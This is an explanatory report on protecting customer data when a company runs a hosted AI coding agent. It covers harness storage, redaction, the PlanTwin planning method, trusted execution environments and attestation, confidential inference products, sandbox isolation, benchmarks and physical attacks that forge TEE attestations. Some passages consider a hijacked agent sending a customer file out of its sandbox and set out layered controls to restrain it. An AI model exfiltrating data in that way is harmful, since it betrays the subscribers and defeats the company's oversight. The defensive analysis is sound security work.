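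A company that wants to run the harness itself can build one with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a code library for making agents. It can then keep the session history in its own database, much as in Anthropic's November service, while the model remains at OpenAI. The company still has to check whether OpenAI stores responses from the part of its API that the harness calls.

With both companies, then, the customer keeps the transcript by running the harness and its storage, not just the sandbox. Buyers should consider this distinction first, since sales material tends to emphasise where the files are stored.

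Some companies have decided that running agents themselves takes too much work. Every, a media and software company, used to run dozens of agents on rented virtual machines with the open-source program OpenClaw. In October 2026 it moved to Anthropic's hosted Managed Agents. According to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent's Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026), a machine-written summary of Every's own article, the agents needed constant monitoring, staff had to repair crashes by hand, logins kept expiring, conversations reset every day, and the agents' memory systems overlapped. Every's small team wanted to spend its time on what the agent could do for people.

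ClawBeat's *Why We Replaced Personal Agents With One for the Whole Company* (2026) reports that Every also replaced its personal agents with one that the whole company shares, and deleted more than 86,000 lines of code. That number overstates what hosting alone saved, because Every was dropping a product that few users kept using. The case is still useful evidence about the upkeep of self-run agents, but it offers little evidence about privacy, because neither summary lists privacy among the reasons and Every's agents were already running on another company's machines. A business with payment records to protect could reasonably decide to put up with the same crashes and expired logins.

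### Giving the model less to read

Every arrangement sends the prompt outside the company, so the remaining option is to put less data in it. The simplest way to do this is to keep unnecessary data out of the sandbox. The subscription company could replace the old customer file with invented records before the agent starts. There would then be no real records from that file to filter out, but the invented ones may not reproduce a fault that depends on a quirk of the real data.

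If the agent does need real records, the company can process them locally and return only the answer. Anthropic lets a worker offer the customer's own tools to the agent. The company could replace the general-purpose shell with two tools. One would search the payments for duplicate charges and return an internal account number, and the other would run the tests and report which ones failed. The model would never receive a subscriber's name. But somebody has to write these tools in advance and guess what the agent will need, and diagnosing an unfamiliar fault may require a broader search than the tools allow.

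Redaction keeps the agent flexible by filtering what it reads. A program searches each tool result for names, card numbers, passwords and the like, and removes them before the text goes to the model. It can replace each name with its own stand-in throughout, so the model can still link two charges to one person. In the November service, the customer's own gateway would be a natural place for the filter, since every model request can pass through it.

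Redaction misses some sensitive data. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PlanTwin*, tested a redaction program that looks for recognisable patterns of text. It missed 16.5% of the sensitive items overall. In coding tasks it missed 88%, mostly because it didn't recognise database logins and passwords written directly into the code. A billing repository is likely to contain both. Passwords are harder to recognise than e-mail addresses because they can look like any other string of characters.

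### Planning without seeing the files

Yu and colleagues proposed a more radical approach, in which a cloud model plans the work without reading the customer's files. They assume that the provider is honest but curious and that everything on the customer's side is trustworthy. Their system, PlanTwin, builds a simplified description of the files, called a digital twin, in four stages.

1. A local program classifies each item by type and possible use, for example as a code file, a log or a container of secrets.
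2. It removes names, addresses, file paths, keys and other identifying details.
3. It replaces exact values with broad categories. A file becomes small, medium or large, and its date becomes today, recent or stale.
4. It puts the remaining information into a fixed format with no free text.

For the billing task, the model might receive a description of "artifact_3" as a set of old, restricted, structured records and "artifact_7" as a code module connected to it. It responds with a plan of permitted operations, such as comparing two items or auditing a module. A local program called the gatekeeper checks each step, carries it out on the real files and puts the result through stages 2 to 4 before returning it.

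Many harmless answers can add up to a revealing one, so the gatekeeper also keeps a running total of what it has disclosed about each item. If Δ*ₜ*(*o*) is the cost of the new information released about item *o* at turn *t*, the total after *T* turns is

*B*(*o*) = Δ₁(*o*) + Δ₂(*o*) + … + Δ*_T*(*o*).

The gatekeeper allows another release only if the new total would stay at or below a limit, τ(*o*). The researchers weighted each kind of detail by judging how much it would help someone identify the item. An item's type adds 0.5 to the total, its more specific role 2, its sensitivity 1, its age 0.5, each label for its contents 1, and each link to another item 3.

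Suppose the model learns the customer file's type, role, sensitivity and age, and that the file contains names and payments. The total is 0.5 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 6. Revealing the file's link to the billing code would raise it to 9. If the limit were 8 (an invented figure), the gatekeeper would refuse to reveal the link, even if the model needed it to plan the repair. Yu and colleagues offer the budget as a practical rule and don't claim it guarantees privacy.

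The researchers tested PlanTwin on 60 invented tasks from ten fields, including debugging, database administration and document review. The plan score compares the operations in the approved plan with the ones the researchers expected, and 1 is a perfect match. If a task calls for four operations and the plan has four, but only three are right, the score is 0.75.

| What the planner worked from | Planner | Plan score | Sensitive items withheld from the cloud |
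|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | No protection |
| Redacted text | Kimi K2.5 | 0.887 | 83.5% |
| PlanTwin's description | GLM 5 | 0.810 | 100% |
| PlanTwin's description | Kimi K2.5 | 0.808 | 100% |
| PlanTwin's description | MiniMax M2.5 | 0.792 | 100% |
| PlanTwin's description | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.689 | 100% |
| Hand-written rules | No cloud model | 0.653 | 100% |
| Local files | Best small local model tested | 0.567 | 100% |

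With Kimi K2.5, hiding the files lowered the score by about 4%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there were too few tasks to conclude that the two methods work equally well. Redacted text scored higher than full text, although it contains less information, so gaps of a few hundredths are probably weak evidence that one method is better than another. Hand-written rules scored 0.653 without any cloud model, which suggests that a planner can get much of the score by choosing the usual operations for a type of task.

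The 100% privacy result means only that none of the sensitive items in the test files appeared in what the planner received. A planner could still infer the kind of project from the file types and the links between files, particularly if it already had some information about the company. Yu and colleagues try to limit such inference but accept that they may not be able to eliminate it.

The biggest limitation for the billing task is that the score measures plans, but the company needs a working repair. PlanTwin's cloud model never sees the code, so something on the company's side has to find out why subscribers are paying twice and write the fix. The cloud model adds little if the company already has a local tool that can do this. But if the company lets the cloud model request one line of code at a time, the model can reconstruct the file. Yu and colleagues recognise this tradeoff and recommend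 medium-sized operations, such as "audit this module". That works best when the model coordinates tools that already do the detailed work, as in testing a software release or sorting security alerts.

The subscription company could check its billing code for passwords and then show the model all of it, while letting the model query subscribers' records only through local tools that return account numbers. This would protect the subscribers, who never agreed to have their data sent to the developer, but the developer would still receive the company's source code.

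## How can confidential computing shut the developer out?

Filtering the billing agent's data keeps some of it from the developer, but also gives the model less to work with. Confidential computing would let the model read the whole customer file and all the code by running it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the machine's operator can't read. Many commercial systems of this kind protect data only from the cloud company that owns the machines. Protecting it from the developer is harder, because the developer usually writes the software that runs inside the TEE.

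### One protected request

Ordinary encryption leaves the prompt readable in memory while the model processes it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains how a TEE protects the prompt during that time. For one request from the billing agent, the steps would be as follows.

1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that it never reveals to any software. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.
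2. The hardware measures each piece of software as it loads, from the firmware to the program that runs the model. A measurement is a hash, a short number computed from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a different number.
3. The virtual machine generates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the TEE.
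4. The hardware produces an attestation that contains the measurements and vouches for the public key. The signature traces back to a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
5. The client, the program on the company's side that sends the prompt, checks the signature and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
6. The client encrypts the prompt with the public key. The network and the provider's other machines carry it without being able to read it.
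7. The program inside the TEE decrypts the prompt and passes it over an encrypted link to a graphics processor (GPU), which runs the model with its own protections switched on.
8. The program encrypts the reply so that only the client can read it.

The measurements in step 2 build on one another. If *m*ₙ is the measurement of the *n*th piece of software and *H* is the hash function, the hardware updates a running value *R* by the rule

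*R*ₙ = *H*(*R*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *m*ₙ),

where ‖ means joining the two numbers end to end. Leaving out a piece, altering it or loading it in a different order changes the final value, so the client can check a long chain of software by comparing a few numbers.

The attestation has to cover the public key as well as the software. Otherwise the operator could show the client a genuine attestation with its own key, read the prompt, and pass it on to the real TEE. The client also needs proof that the attestation is recent, which it can get by sending a random number and checking that the signed statement includes it. Meta's WhatsApp service originally lacked this check, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from late 2025. An attacker who had once extracted a key from a machine could have kept presenting an old attestation. Meta has since fixed the flaw.

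### How the reference design handles keys and GPUs

The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic treats hiding the prompts and hiding the weights as separate goals. A system can do one without the other, so a developer can truthfully advertise "confidential inference" that protects only its own model. Customers therefore need to check whether the service also hides their prompts.

In the white paper's reference design, ordinary programs on the host machine start the TEE and carry encrypted traffic to and from it. Inside the TEE, a general-purpose loader decrypts the weights and prompts and runs the model. It can communicate with the outside only through one predefined channel. The loader has no secrets built into it, because anyone with a copy could extract them.

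The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary storage. The key that decrypts them is held in a key management service, which stores keys and uses them only as its policy allows. The loader connects to this service and presents an attestation containing a temporary public key. The service checks that the measurements match the approved program, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary key, and sends the result back. The host relays this message but can't decrypt it. An altered loader would have different measurements and get no key.

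Customers can use key release too. The subscription company could encrypt its data and have its own key service release the key only to a program whose measurements the company has approved.

This gives a lot of power to whoever can edit the key service's policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud company, finds the encrypted weights, and gets permission to decrypt them simply by editing the policy. Running the key service on the model owner's own machine avoids that attack, but then the owner has to build the service securely and check attestations correctly. A third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves. The two highest security levels in RAND's report on protecting weights effectively require this, but this design is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent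 storage and would lose the key whenever they shut down.

The GPU also needs protection, because it is a separate device from the main processor. Some GPUs have their own TEE features. They accept encrypted data, keep it isolated while they work, turn off debugging tools and produce attestations. In one design, only the GPU can decrypt the data, and the main processor passes it along. In another, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the GPU. Cohere's service uses the second design, with a protected virtual machine and a protected NVIDIA GPU.

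The other approach attaches a GPU without such features to the main processor's TEE. Either the hardware allows only the TEE to use the GPU, or the whole virtual machine, including the GPU, counts as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

Even the first approach has limits. *Confidential Prompting* notes that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data on its way to and from the GPU but not in the GPU's own memory, where protection depends on isolation. The white paper also doesn't cover the connections between GPUs. Large models usually run on several GPUs at once, so a buyer would need to ask about those connections separately.

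### Keeping out the developer

In step 5, the client compares the measurements with the ones it expects. If the developer wrote the program and supplied the expected values, a match shows only that the developer is running the program it said it would. That program could still copy every prompt to a log. Confidential inference on Microsoft's Azure cloud has this weakness, according to *Confidential Prompting*.

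Before looking at the program, the customer should find out where the prompt is decrypted. In one of the white paper's two options, the client encrypts the prompt for the service's entry point, an ordinary server that decrypts it and forwards it to the TEE. Whoever runs that server can read the prompt, so if the developer runs it, even a perfectly secure TEE won't keep the developer out. In the other option, only the TEE can decrypt the prompt.

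A hosted agent's harness assembles each prompt from the session history, so it handles the text before it is encrypted for the model. If the harness runs on the developer's ordinary servers, the developer can read the subscribers' rows there, even if the model itself is well protected. To prevent this, the harness has to run on the customer's side or inside a TEE that the customer can check.

Next, somebody other than the developer has to read the source code. The white paper allows the model owner and the service provider either to share the code with each other or to publish it. Only publication lets the customer, or an expert it trusts, check that the program doesn't save or send out prompts. Publishing the loader shouldn't give away the model, since the weights aren't in it. But *Confidential Prompting* says commercial providers are unlikely to be willing to publish all the software that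 serves a model. That software may include speed improvements they would rather keep from competitors.

Even if the source code is clean, a program that only the developer compiles may contain something the source doesn't. The strongest remedy is a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file whoever runs it. An outsider can then compile the published source, compute the measurements and compare them with those in the attestation. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the program into an image for the TEE. If the build isn't reproducible, experts can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or a third party can build the program and publish evidence that it is sound.

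Attackers can also compromise a program through the tools used to build it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which software for building TEE programs downloaded some of its tools over an unencrypted connection. Someone with access to the network could have replaced them with malicious versions. A developer might then have published clean source code and unknowingly shipped a program that leaked prompts.

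Even with reproducible builds, a developer can run the public version for most customers and a special version for one. A public log of releases makes this harder. Anyone can read the log, the operator can add to it but not quietly rewrite it, and clients refuse to send data to software that isn't on it. To spy on the subscription company, the developer would have to publish the spying version, where researchers could find it. The log only shows that nobody received a secret release. A listed release could still be unsafe, so the log works best when people inspect the releases.

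An outside audit helps customers who lack access to the code or the skill to review it. But it covers only the version the auditors examined, and developers update their software often. The white paper suggests that an audit of the loader could stay valid longer because the loader is separate from the weights, so the same loader can run many models and may rarely need to change. Auditors also want reproducible builds. According to the *Private AI clouds* essay, when Trail of Bits audited Meta's service, it rated the lack of them a high-severity problem because changing a single instruction in one program could be enough to create a backdoor.

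Customers must still trust the maker of the hardware. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA supply the chips for many TEEs and generally have no part in running the service, but Apple and Google make their own chips, operate the servers and supply the models. An attestation from their hardware is therefore evidence about a company from equipment that the same company designed. It can't fully protect a customer who suspects the company as a whole, but it can expose a rogue employee or an intruder, and a company that faked it would have to corrupt its own hardware on a scale that might be hard to hide.

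### What four designs let a user check

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI tasks that are too demanding for the user's device. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Cohere sells businesses an encrypted version of its Model Vault. *Confidential Prompting* describes Petridish, a research prototype from Yale University.

| | Apple | Google | Cohere | Petridish |
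|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code open to outsiders | Parts of the security-critical code | None as of late 2025 | Open according to Cohere's documentation; full release still planned in September 2026 | All the shared software, by design |
| Can outsiders rebuild the program and compare it? | Not fully as of late 2025 | No | Yes, where the source is available | Yes, by design |
| Other evidence | Public log; test environment for researchers | Summary of an outside audit | Attestation that an Intel service checks | Attestation that both users and developer can check |
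| Whose hardware | Apple's | Google's | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | NVIDIA GPU in the prototype |
| Who still has to be trusted | Apple, for the chips and unpublished code | Google, for nearly everything | The chip makers, and authors of closed platform software | The chip makers, and the operating system in the TEE |

Apple's design has the more developed checks of the two consumer services. When it introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, Apple promised to list every production release in a public log and to have its devices refuse to send data to unlisted software. Outside companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, relay the requests and remove the user's network address, so an Apple insider who compromised one server would struggle to steer a particular person's requests to it. Apple also looks for tampering by taking X-ray and optical scans of its circuit boards during manufacture and later inspecting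 samples of the machines in use.

Google's users had much less information to judge by in late 2025. The *Private AI clouds* essay found no published source code, only a summary of an audit by the security firm NCC, and little public information on how Google had added a TEE to its own AI chips. Users had to take more of the service's design on trust, though this doesn't suggest that it leaks data. This may have changed at both companies since then.

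Cohere's case is closer to what the subscription company needs, because Cohere develops models and is trying to keep itself out of customers' data. In Cohere's design, the customer's client encrypts prompts with keys generated inside the TEE, and each customer gets dedicated machines. Intel's Trust Authority, which is separate from Cohere and the cloud company, checks the attestation, and an optional service lets the customer verify Trust Authority itself. Some low-level software from the hardware and cloud companies remains closed, so customers can confirm that it is a genuine, known version but can't see what it does.

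The documentation describes the build process and the software inside the protected machine as open source. But *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported in September that Cohere was still planning to open the full serving stack, so that auditors could check that it doesn't log or leak data. Cohere may have opened it since, or the documentation may describe the intended result. A customer should ask for the source code of the exact version it will use. Without the code, the customer can verify that Cohere isn't secretly changing the program but must trust Cohere's account of what the program does.

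Petridish is designed to keep the developer out even if the developer's own serving software is untrustworthy. It lets users share one model by splitting up the calculation. Giving each user a separate copy of the model inside the TEE would be simple, but a model with 13 billion parameters takes up about 26 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte GPU could hold only three copies.

To write a reply, a model first processes the prompt and stores a set of numbers for each token. It then writes the reply one token at a time. For each new token, it repeatedly takes weighted averages of the numbers stored for the earlier tokens. Petridish keeps the prompt's numbers in a private process for each user, while a shared process writes the replies for everyone. If the prompt's tokens have total weight *w*ₚ and average *a*ₚ, and the reply's tokens so far have total weight *w*ᵣ and average *a*ᵣ, the overall average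 is

*a* = (*w*ₚ*a*ₚ + *w*ᵣ*a*ᵣ) / (*w*ₚ + *w*ᵣ).

If the prompt has weight 3 and average 10, and the reply has weight 1 and average 2, the overall average is (3 × 10 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 8. This is the same as if one process had handled all the tokens, so the split doesn't change the model's answer. The shared process needs only the prompt's totals, so it never receives the prompt itself.

The protected machine's operating system restricts what each process can send out. Neither the developer nor the users have administrative control of the machine, so they can't quietly change those restrictions. Everyone can inspect the common software and check the attestation before handing over any secrets.

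The shared process can still read the replies. The Yale researchers rely on earlier experiments in which attackers recovered little of a prompt from the model's answer. Those results are less reassuring for an agent, because its replies contain file names, new code and commands. If the billing agent writes a command to look up a subscriber, the reply contains the subscriber's account number. The limits on outbound traffic would then have to stop the developer's process from passing the number on.

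### What is available for the strongest models

In 2025, while fighting the *New York Times'* demands for user chats, OpenAI promised client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages, which would keep conversations "private and inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". Since the model has to read the messages to answer them, the *Private AI clouds* essay interprets the plan as a TEE-based service. It gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch one by mid-2027.

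OpenAI is testing Private Inference, a product for businesses that is meant to keep prompts and replies hidden from OpenAI inside attested environments whose security outsiders can verify. OpenAI introduced it on 29 September 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers was trying it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The product is an early alpha version without a published price, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *OpenAI测试“私密推理”*). OpenAI still appears to be planning the encryption it promised for ordinary ChatGPT messages.

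If Private Inference works as described, it would be the first of these arrangements to let the billing agent use one of OpenAI's strongest models without showing OpenAI the records. A customer in the pilot would want to know who supplies the expected measurements, whether anyone outside OpenAI can read and rebuild the software, and where the harness has to run. Without good answers, the customer would still be relying on OpenAI's promise, though about the program inside the TEE rather than its staff.

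Anthropic helped write the reference design, but Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the privacy product it announced in September, deals with stored data and doesn't hide prompts while the model processes them.

Customers can also keep Claude prompts from Anthropic by having another company run the model. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2 December 2026) announced that Claude can run in customers' data centres, on machines that Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), installs and operates. The models run through Bedrock, the AWS service for using other companies' models. Amazon says that model providers have no access to customers' content on Bedrock, and that the service can shut out AWS's operators during inference. AWS has also begun a preview of Managed Agents on Bedrock, which uses Anthropic's harness on a service that AWS operates.

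These arrangements exclude Anthropic by putting Amazon in charge of the machines. That may be enough for a company that already trusts Amazon with its databases. A company that wants proof would need to know whether its own client can check an attestation from the machine running Claude before sending a prompt, and who has inspected the software that the attestation identifies.

### Putting the agent's sandbox in a TEE

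A TEE around the model protects the text sent to it, but not the agent's files, which are in the sandbox. On 9 November 2026, AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes, which can add some of a TEE's protections where the agent's commands run. AWS says on its Compute Blog that the product gives each container the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine, with "zero operator access" and cryptographic attestation.

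According to *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), customers of AWS's two main container services can choose between two sandbox modes. The isolated mode protects the host machine and neighbouring workloads from whatever is in the sandbox. The confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the host's administrators and can require attestation before a key service releases any secrets. The sandbox borrows processors and memory from the customer's main virtual machine but runs beside it, and AWS's hypervisor separates them. An administrator of the main machine therefore doesn't automatically control the sandbox.

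For the billing task, the company could keep the repository encrypted and set its key policy to release the key only to one approved sandbox image. When a session starts, the sandbox presents its attestation, receives the key and decrypts the files. The company's system administrators couldn't read the customer records from the host, but anyone with permission to change the key policy could still give themselves access.

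AWS had offered a more restrictive kind of TEE for years. Its *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes virtual machines that have no permanent storage, interactive access or outside network connection, and that even the most privileged user of the main machine can't enter. This design suits a small program that decrypts card numbers better than it suits an agent that has to install software, edit files and upload a repair.

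AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* says that nobody at AWS can log in to these host machines or read a customer's memory. Such claims are hard for outsiders to check, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has verified this one. AWS designed both the hypervisor and the attestation system, so a customer that regards AWS as malicious would need a different provider.

AWS's new Nitro sandboxes can't directly access a GPU, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026). A large model therefore has to run elsewhere, and the agent must send it whatever it needs to read. The model also runs outside the microVMs in AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents*. These microVMs serve as self-hosted sandboxes for Anthropic's service, so Anthropic still receives every tool result.

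A company would need several layers to restrain everyone who might misuse the billing records.

| Layer | Whom it restrains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with its own kernel | The agent, and any hostile code it runs | Anything the agent may legitimately change or send |
| Limits on outbound traffic | A hijacked agent trying to contact a stranger | Misuse of the permitted services |
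| Confidential mode with key release | The customer's own host administrators | Changes to the key policy or the approved software |
| AWS's restrictions on its operators | AWS staff | AWS as designer of the system |
| TEE around the model, running software that outsiders have checked | The model's developer and the cloud company hosting it | What the model decides to do; the timing and size of requests |

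Nitro Sandboxes still need limits on outbound traffic, as Cross (2026) points out in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*. Attestation identifies the software that the sandbox started with, but it can't measure in advance the new commands that an agent writes and runs. A hijacked agent could receive the key to the customer file through the normal process and then try to send the file out of the sandbox.

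To combine all these layers, the company would run the harness inside its confidential sandbox. The harness would check the attestation of the model's TEE, encrypt each prompt so that only that TEE could decrypt it, and keep the session history encrypted with the company's own keys. The developer could still count and charge for requests, but it would not receive the subscribers' names unless the agent wrote them into something that left the sandbox by another route.

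## What have tests and attacks shown about confidential computing for agents?

Running the billing agent's model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) would help little if it made the agent too slow to use, or if someone could break the protection cheaply. In benchmarks on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, the slowdown ranged from under 1% to about 40%, depending mainly on the software and on how much computing each request involved. Researchers have broken both Intel's and AMD's TEEs, in one case with a device that cost less than €50.

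### How much slower a protected model runs

A protected GPU does arithmetic as fast as an unprotected one. Biderman and colleagues traced most of the delay that protection adds to traffic between the main processor and the GPU, because the hardware has to encrypt every instruction and piece of data sent between them. A large model or a long prompt gives the GPU more computation to do per transfer, so the delay becomes a smaller share of the total time.

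Three sets of tests on NVIDIA's H100 show how much the results vary. Biderman and colleagues ran theirs on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2025. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system for serving a model from a TEE on hardware that anyone can buy. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested a cloud virtual machine protected by TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines. All the figures compare a protected run with an unprotected one. A batch is a group of requests that the GPU handles together.

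| Benchmark and hardware | Model size (parameters) | Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues: H100 with an AMD processor | 3 billion | Batches of 4–16 | 28.5% slower |
| Same | 8 billion | Batches of 4–16 | 4.6% slower |
| Same | 32 billion | 256 tokens in, 48 out; average over batches of 1–128 | 0.3% fewer requests per second |
| *OpenPcc*: one H100 with an Intel processor | 8 billion | 32–1,024 tokens in, 128 out; batches of 1–64 | First token 6.73% later, the rest 3.78% slower (medians) |
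| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*: one H100 with an Intel processor | 7 billion (Mistral-7B) | Simulated service traffic | 17.7% fewer tokens per second |
| Same | 30 billion (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | Simulated service traffic | 21.1% fewer tokens per second |

The loss was 21.1% on a 30-billion-parameter model but 0.3% on a 32-billion one, probably because the first, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. The GPU therefore has about as little work per token as it would with a much smaller model. Biderman and colleagues measured an average loss of 22% on their 3-billion model. Many large models now save computing in the same way as Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a model's total size may be a poor guide to how large the loss from protection will be.

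The tests also disagree about whether the overhead grows when busy servers process requests in larger batches. Biderman and colleagues found that it rose significantly with batches of 32 or more. In *OpenPcc*, the added delay before the first token was highest for a single short request, at 28.9%, and fell below 1% for the largest batch of long prompts. *EnclaveX* (2026), which used NVIDIA's newer H200, likewise found that the overhead shrank as batches and prompts grew. The billing agent sends long prompts full of code and command output, so its overhead should be closer to the lower figures.

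The choice of baseline can change a result more than encryption does. When *OpenPcc* ran 64 requests with 1,024-token prompts at once, without protection, each request received 63 tokens a second from the bare model but only 26 from the same model behind an ordinary network service. A benchmark that compared a protected service with the bare model would therefore include the network service's slowdown in the measured effect of encryption.

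Attestation takes far longer than encrypting a prompt, but the client doesn't have to repeat it for every request. In *OpenPcc* it took 2,032 milliseconds, plus 1.53 for the client's own checks. If *N* requests share one attestation, the average cost per request in milliseconds is

*C* = 2,032 / *N* + 1.53.

The delay would average about a quarter of a second per request over eight requests from the billing agent, and 3.6 milliseconds over a thousand. Biderman and colleagues measured a delay of 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat.

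There is less evidence about models that need several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested NVIDIA's B200s, which can also encrypt the traffic between GPUs. Protection reduced throughput by 1–3% on a well-configured system and by 30–40% with standard software. A provider that lost 40% would need about 67% more GPUs to do the same work. The benchmark comes from Confidential.ai, a company that presumably wants protected inference to look affordable, though it also reported the large losses with standard software. Forough and colleagues note that most published tests use models of up to 70 billion parameters, and that nobody has properly measured the delays when many agents share the same protected GPUs.

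One test, *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), did run a whole agent, with the harness, the model and outside applications in separate protected virtual machines on one small device. Queries took at most 5.15% longer than when the same parts ran as ordinary programs. But the models had a billion parameters or fewer, and a chatbot took 290 seconds to answer instead of 278. No commercial chip yet had the Arm technology the design requires, so the researchers used a prototype on a cheap circuit board. On a faster device, the same fixed delays might make up a larger share of the time. The design also has a different purpose from the subscription company's. It hides companies' weights and agent code from the user's device, and assumes that users trust that device with their own data.

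### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for a TEE, but it is still much too slow for agents. *OpenPcc* cites about 0.2 tokens a second for THOR, a system that runs a model this way on GPUs, while *OpenPcc* produced 88 tokens a second for a single user. At those speeds, a 500-token reply would take about 42 minutes with THOR and 6 seconds with *OpenPcc*. The two tests may have used different models, so the comparison is rough. Forough and colleagues put the general slowdown from such cryptographic methods at 100 to 10,000 times.

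SPRINT, another system that *OpenPcc* reviews, adds random noise and divides the calculation among several machines whose owners must not collude. The model also needs further training before use.

Masking is a faster compromise. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* presents Talaria, in which a TEE handles the steps that don't need the weights and sends the heavy multiplication to an ordinary GPU. Let *E* be a list of numbers computed from the prompt and *W* a table of weights. The TEE adds a random mask *M* to *E*, the GPU multiplies the sum by *W*, and the TEE subtracts the mask's share:

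(*E* + *M*)*W* − *MW* = *EW*.

The TEE needs *MW*, but *W* must stay hidden from it. So the GPU multiplies a public table *B* by *W* in advance, and the TEE makes each mask *M* from a secret multiple of *B*.

Suppose *E* is (5, 2) and the two weights are 3 and 4, so the right answer is 5 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 23. If *B* is (1, 1), the GPU returns 7 in advance, which isn't enough to work out both weights. The TEE picks the secret multiplier 10, adds 10 × *B* to *E*, and sends the GPU the result, (15, 12). The GPU returns 93, and the TEE subtracts 10 × 7 to get 23. In the paper's tests, attackers who could identify over 97.5% of tokens from unmasked data identified an average of 1.34% from masked data.

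The mask in this example doesn't fully hide *E*. The GPU's owner knows that *B* is (1, 1), so they can tell that the mask added the same amount to both numbers and that the first number in *E* exceeds the second by 3. Larger tables leak in the same way whenever *B* has fewer rows than *E* has columns, and the design requires this to hide the weights. The paper's privacy proof assumes that the mask is random in every direction, which a mask built this way can't be. An attacker who exploited this leak might therefore recover more than 1.34%.

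Splitting a model between protected and unprotected hardware has already failed to keep the model's weights secret in other systems. Forough and colleagues describe a 2026 attack on systems that prepare secret values once and reuse them to save time. The attack recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes.

### Attacks on memory for under $1,000

For now, a company that wants this kind of protection for a large model will probably have to use a TEE. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in 15 industries by the market-research firm IDC, in which 18% of organisations said they used confidential computing in production and 57% said they were piloting or testing it. The survey covered confidential computing in general, so it doesn't show how many companies protect agents this way, and a pilot may never lead to actual use. According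 to Unmitigated Risk, a blog by a security practitioner, 84% of respondents named checking attestations as their top challenge.

Two of the three physical attacks that researchers published in autumn 2025 also targeted attestation. A server's processor encrypts protected data before sending it to separate memory modules, and in each attack the researchers placed a small circuit board between the two. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). Members of the same team then extended the work to newer machines in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects part of a single program, and SEV-SNP is AMD's TEE for whole virtual machines.

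| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Brief access to the server's motherboard | Under €50 | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | A key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Keys that sign SGX and TDX attestations; a program's secret keys from inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

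Earlier work put the cost of equipment like that used for TEE.fail at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that Battering RAM and WireTap work only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail works on DDR5, the current type. TEE.fail takes three minutes according to Schneier, and about 15 according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

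TEE.fail works because server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeated values and gradually work out a secret. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version can protect a terabyte.

Chuang and colleagues could use a stolen attestation key to sign false statements that passed as genuine. They also ran a language model chat service without TEE protection and passed NVIDIA's attestation check using an attestation from a GPU in a different computer.

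The manufacturers don't plan to fix these flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and Intel told the researchers that no update could change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD also declined to act on Battering RAM and TEE.fail because it considers them out of scope, as it explained in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), respectively. AMD does sometimes fix problems it considers out of scope. According to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it released updates in December 2025 after researchers reported a physical attack that might let someone run their own code on its security processor.

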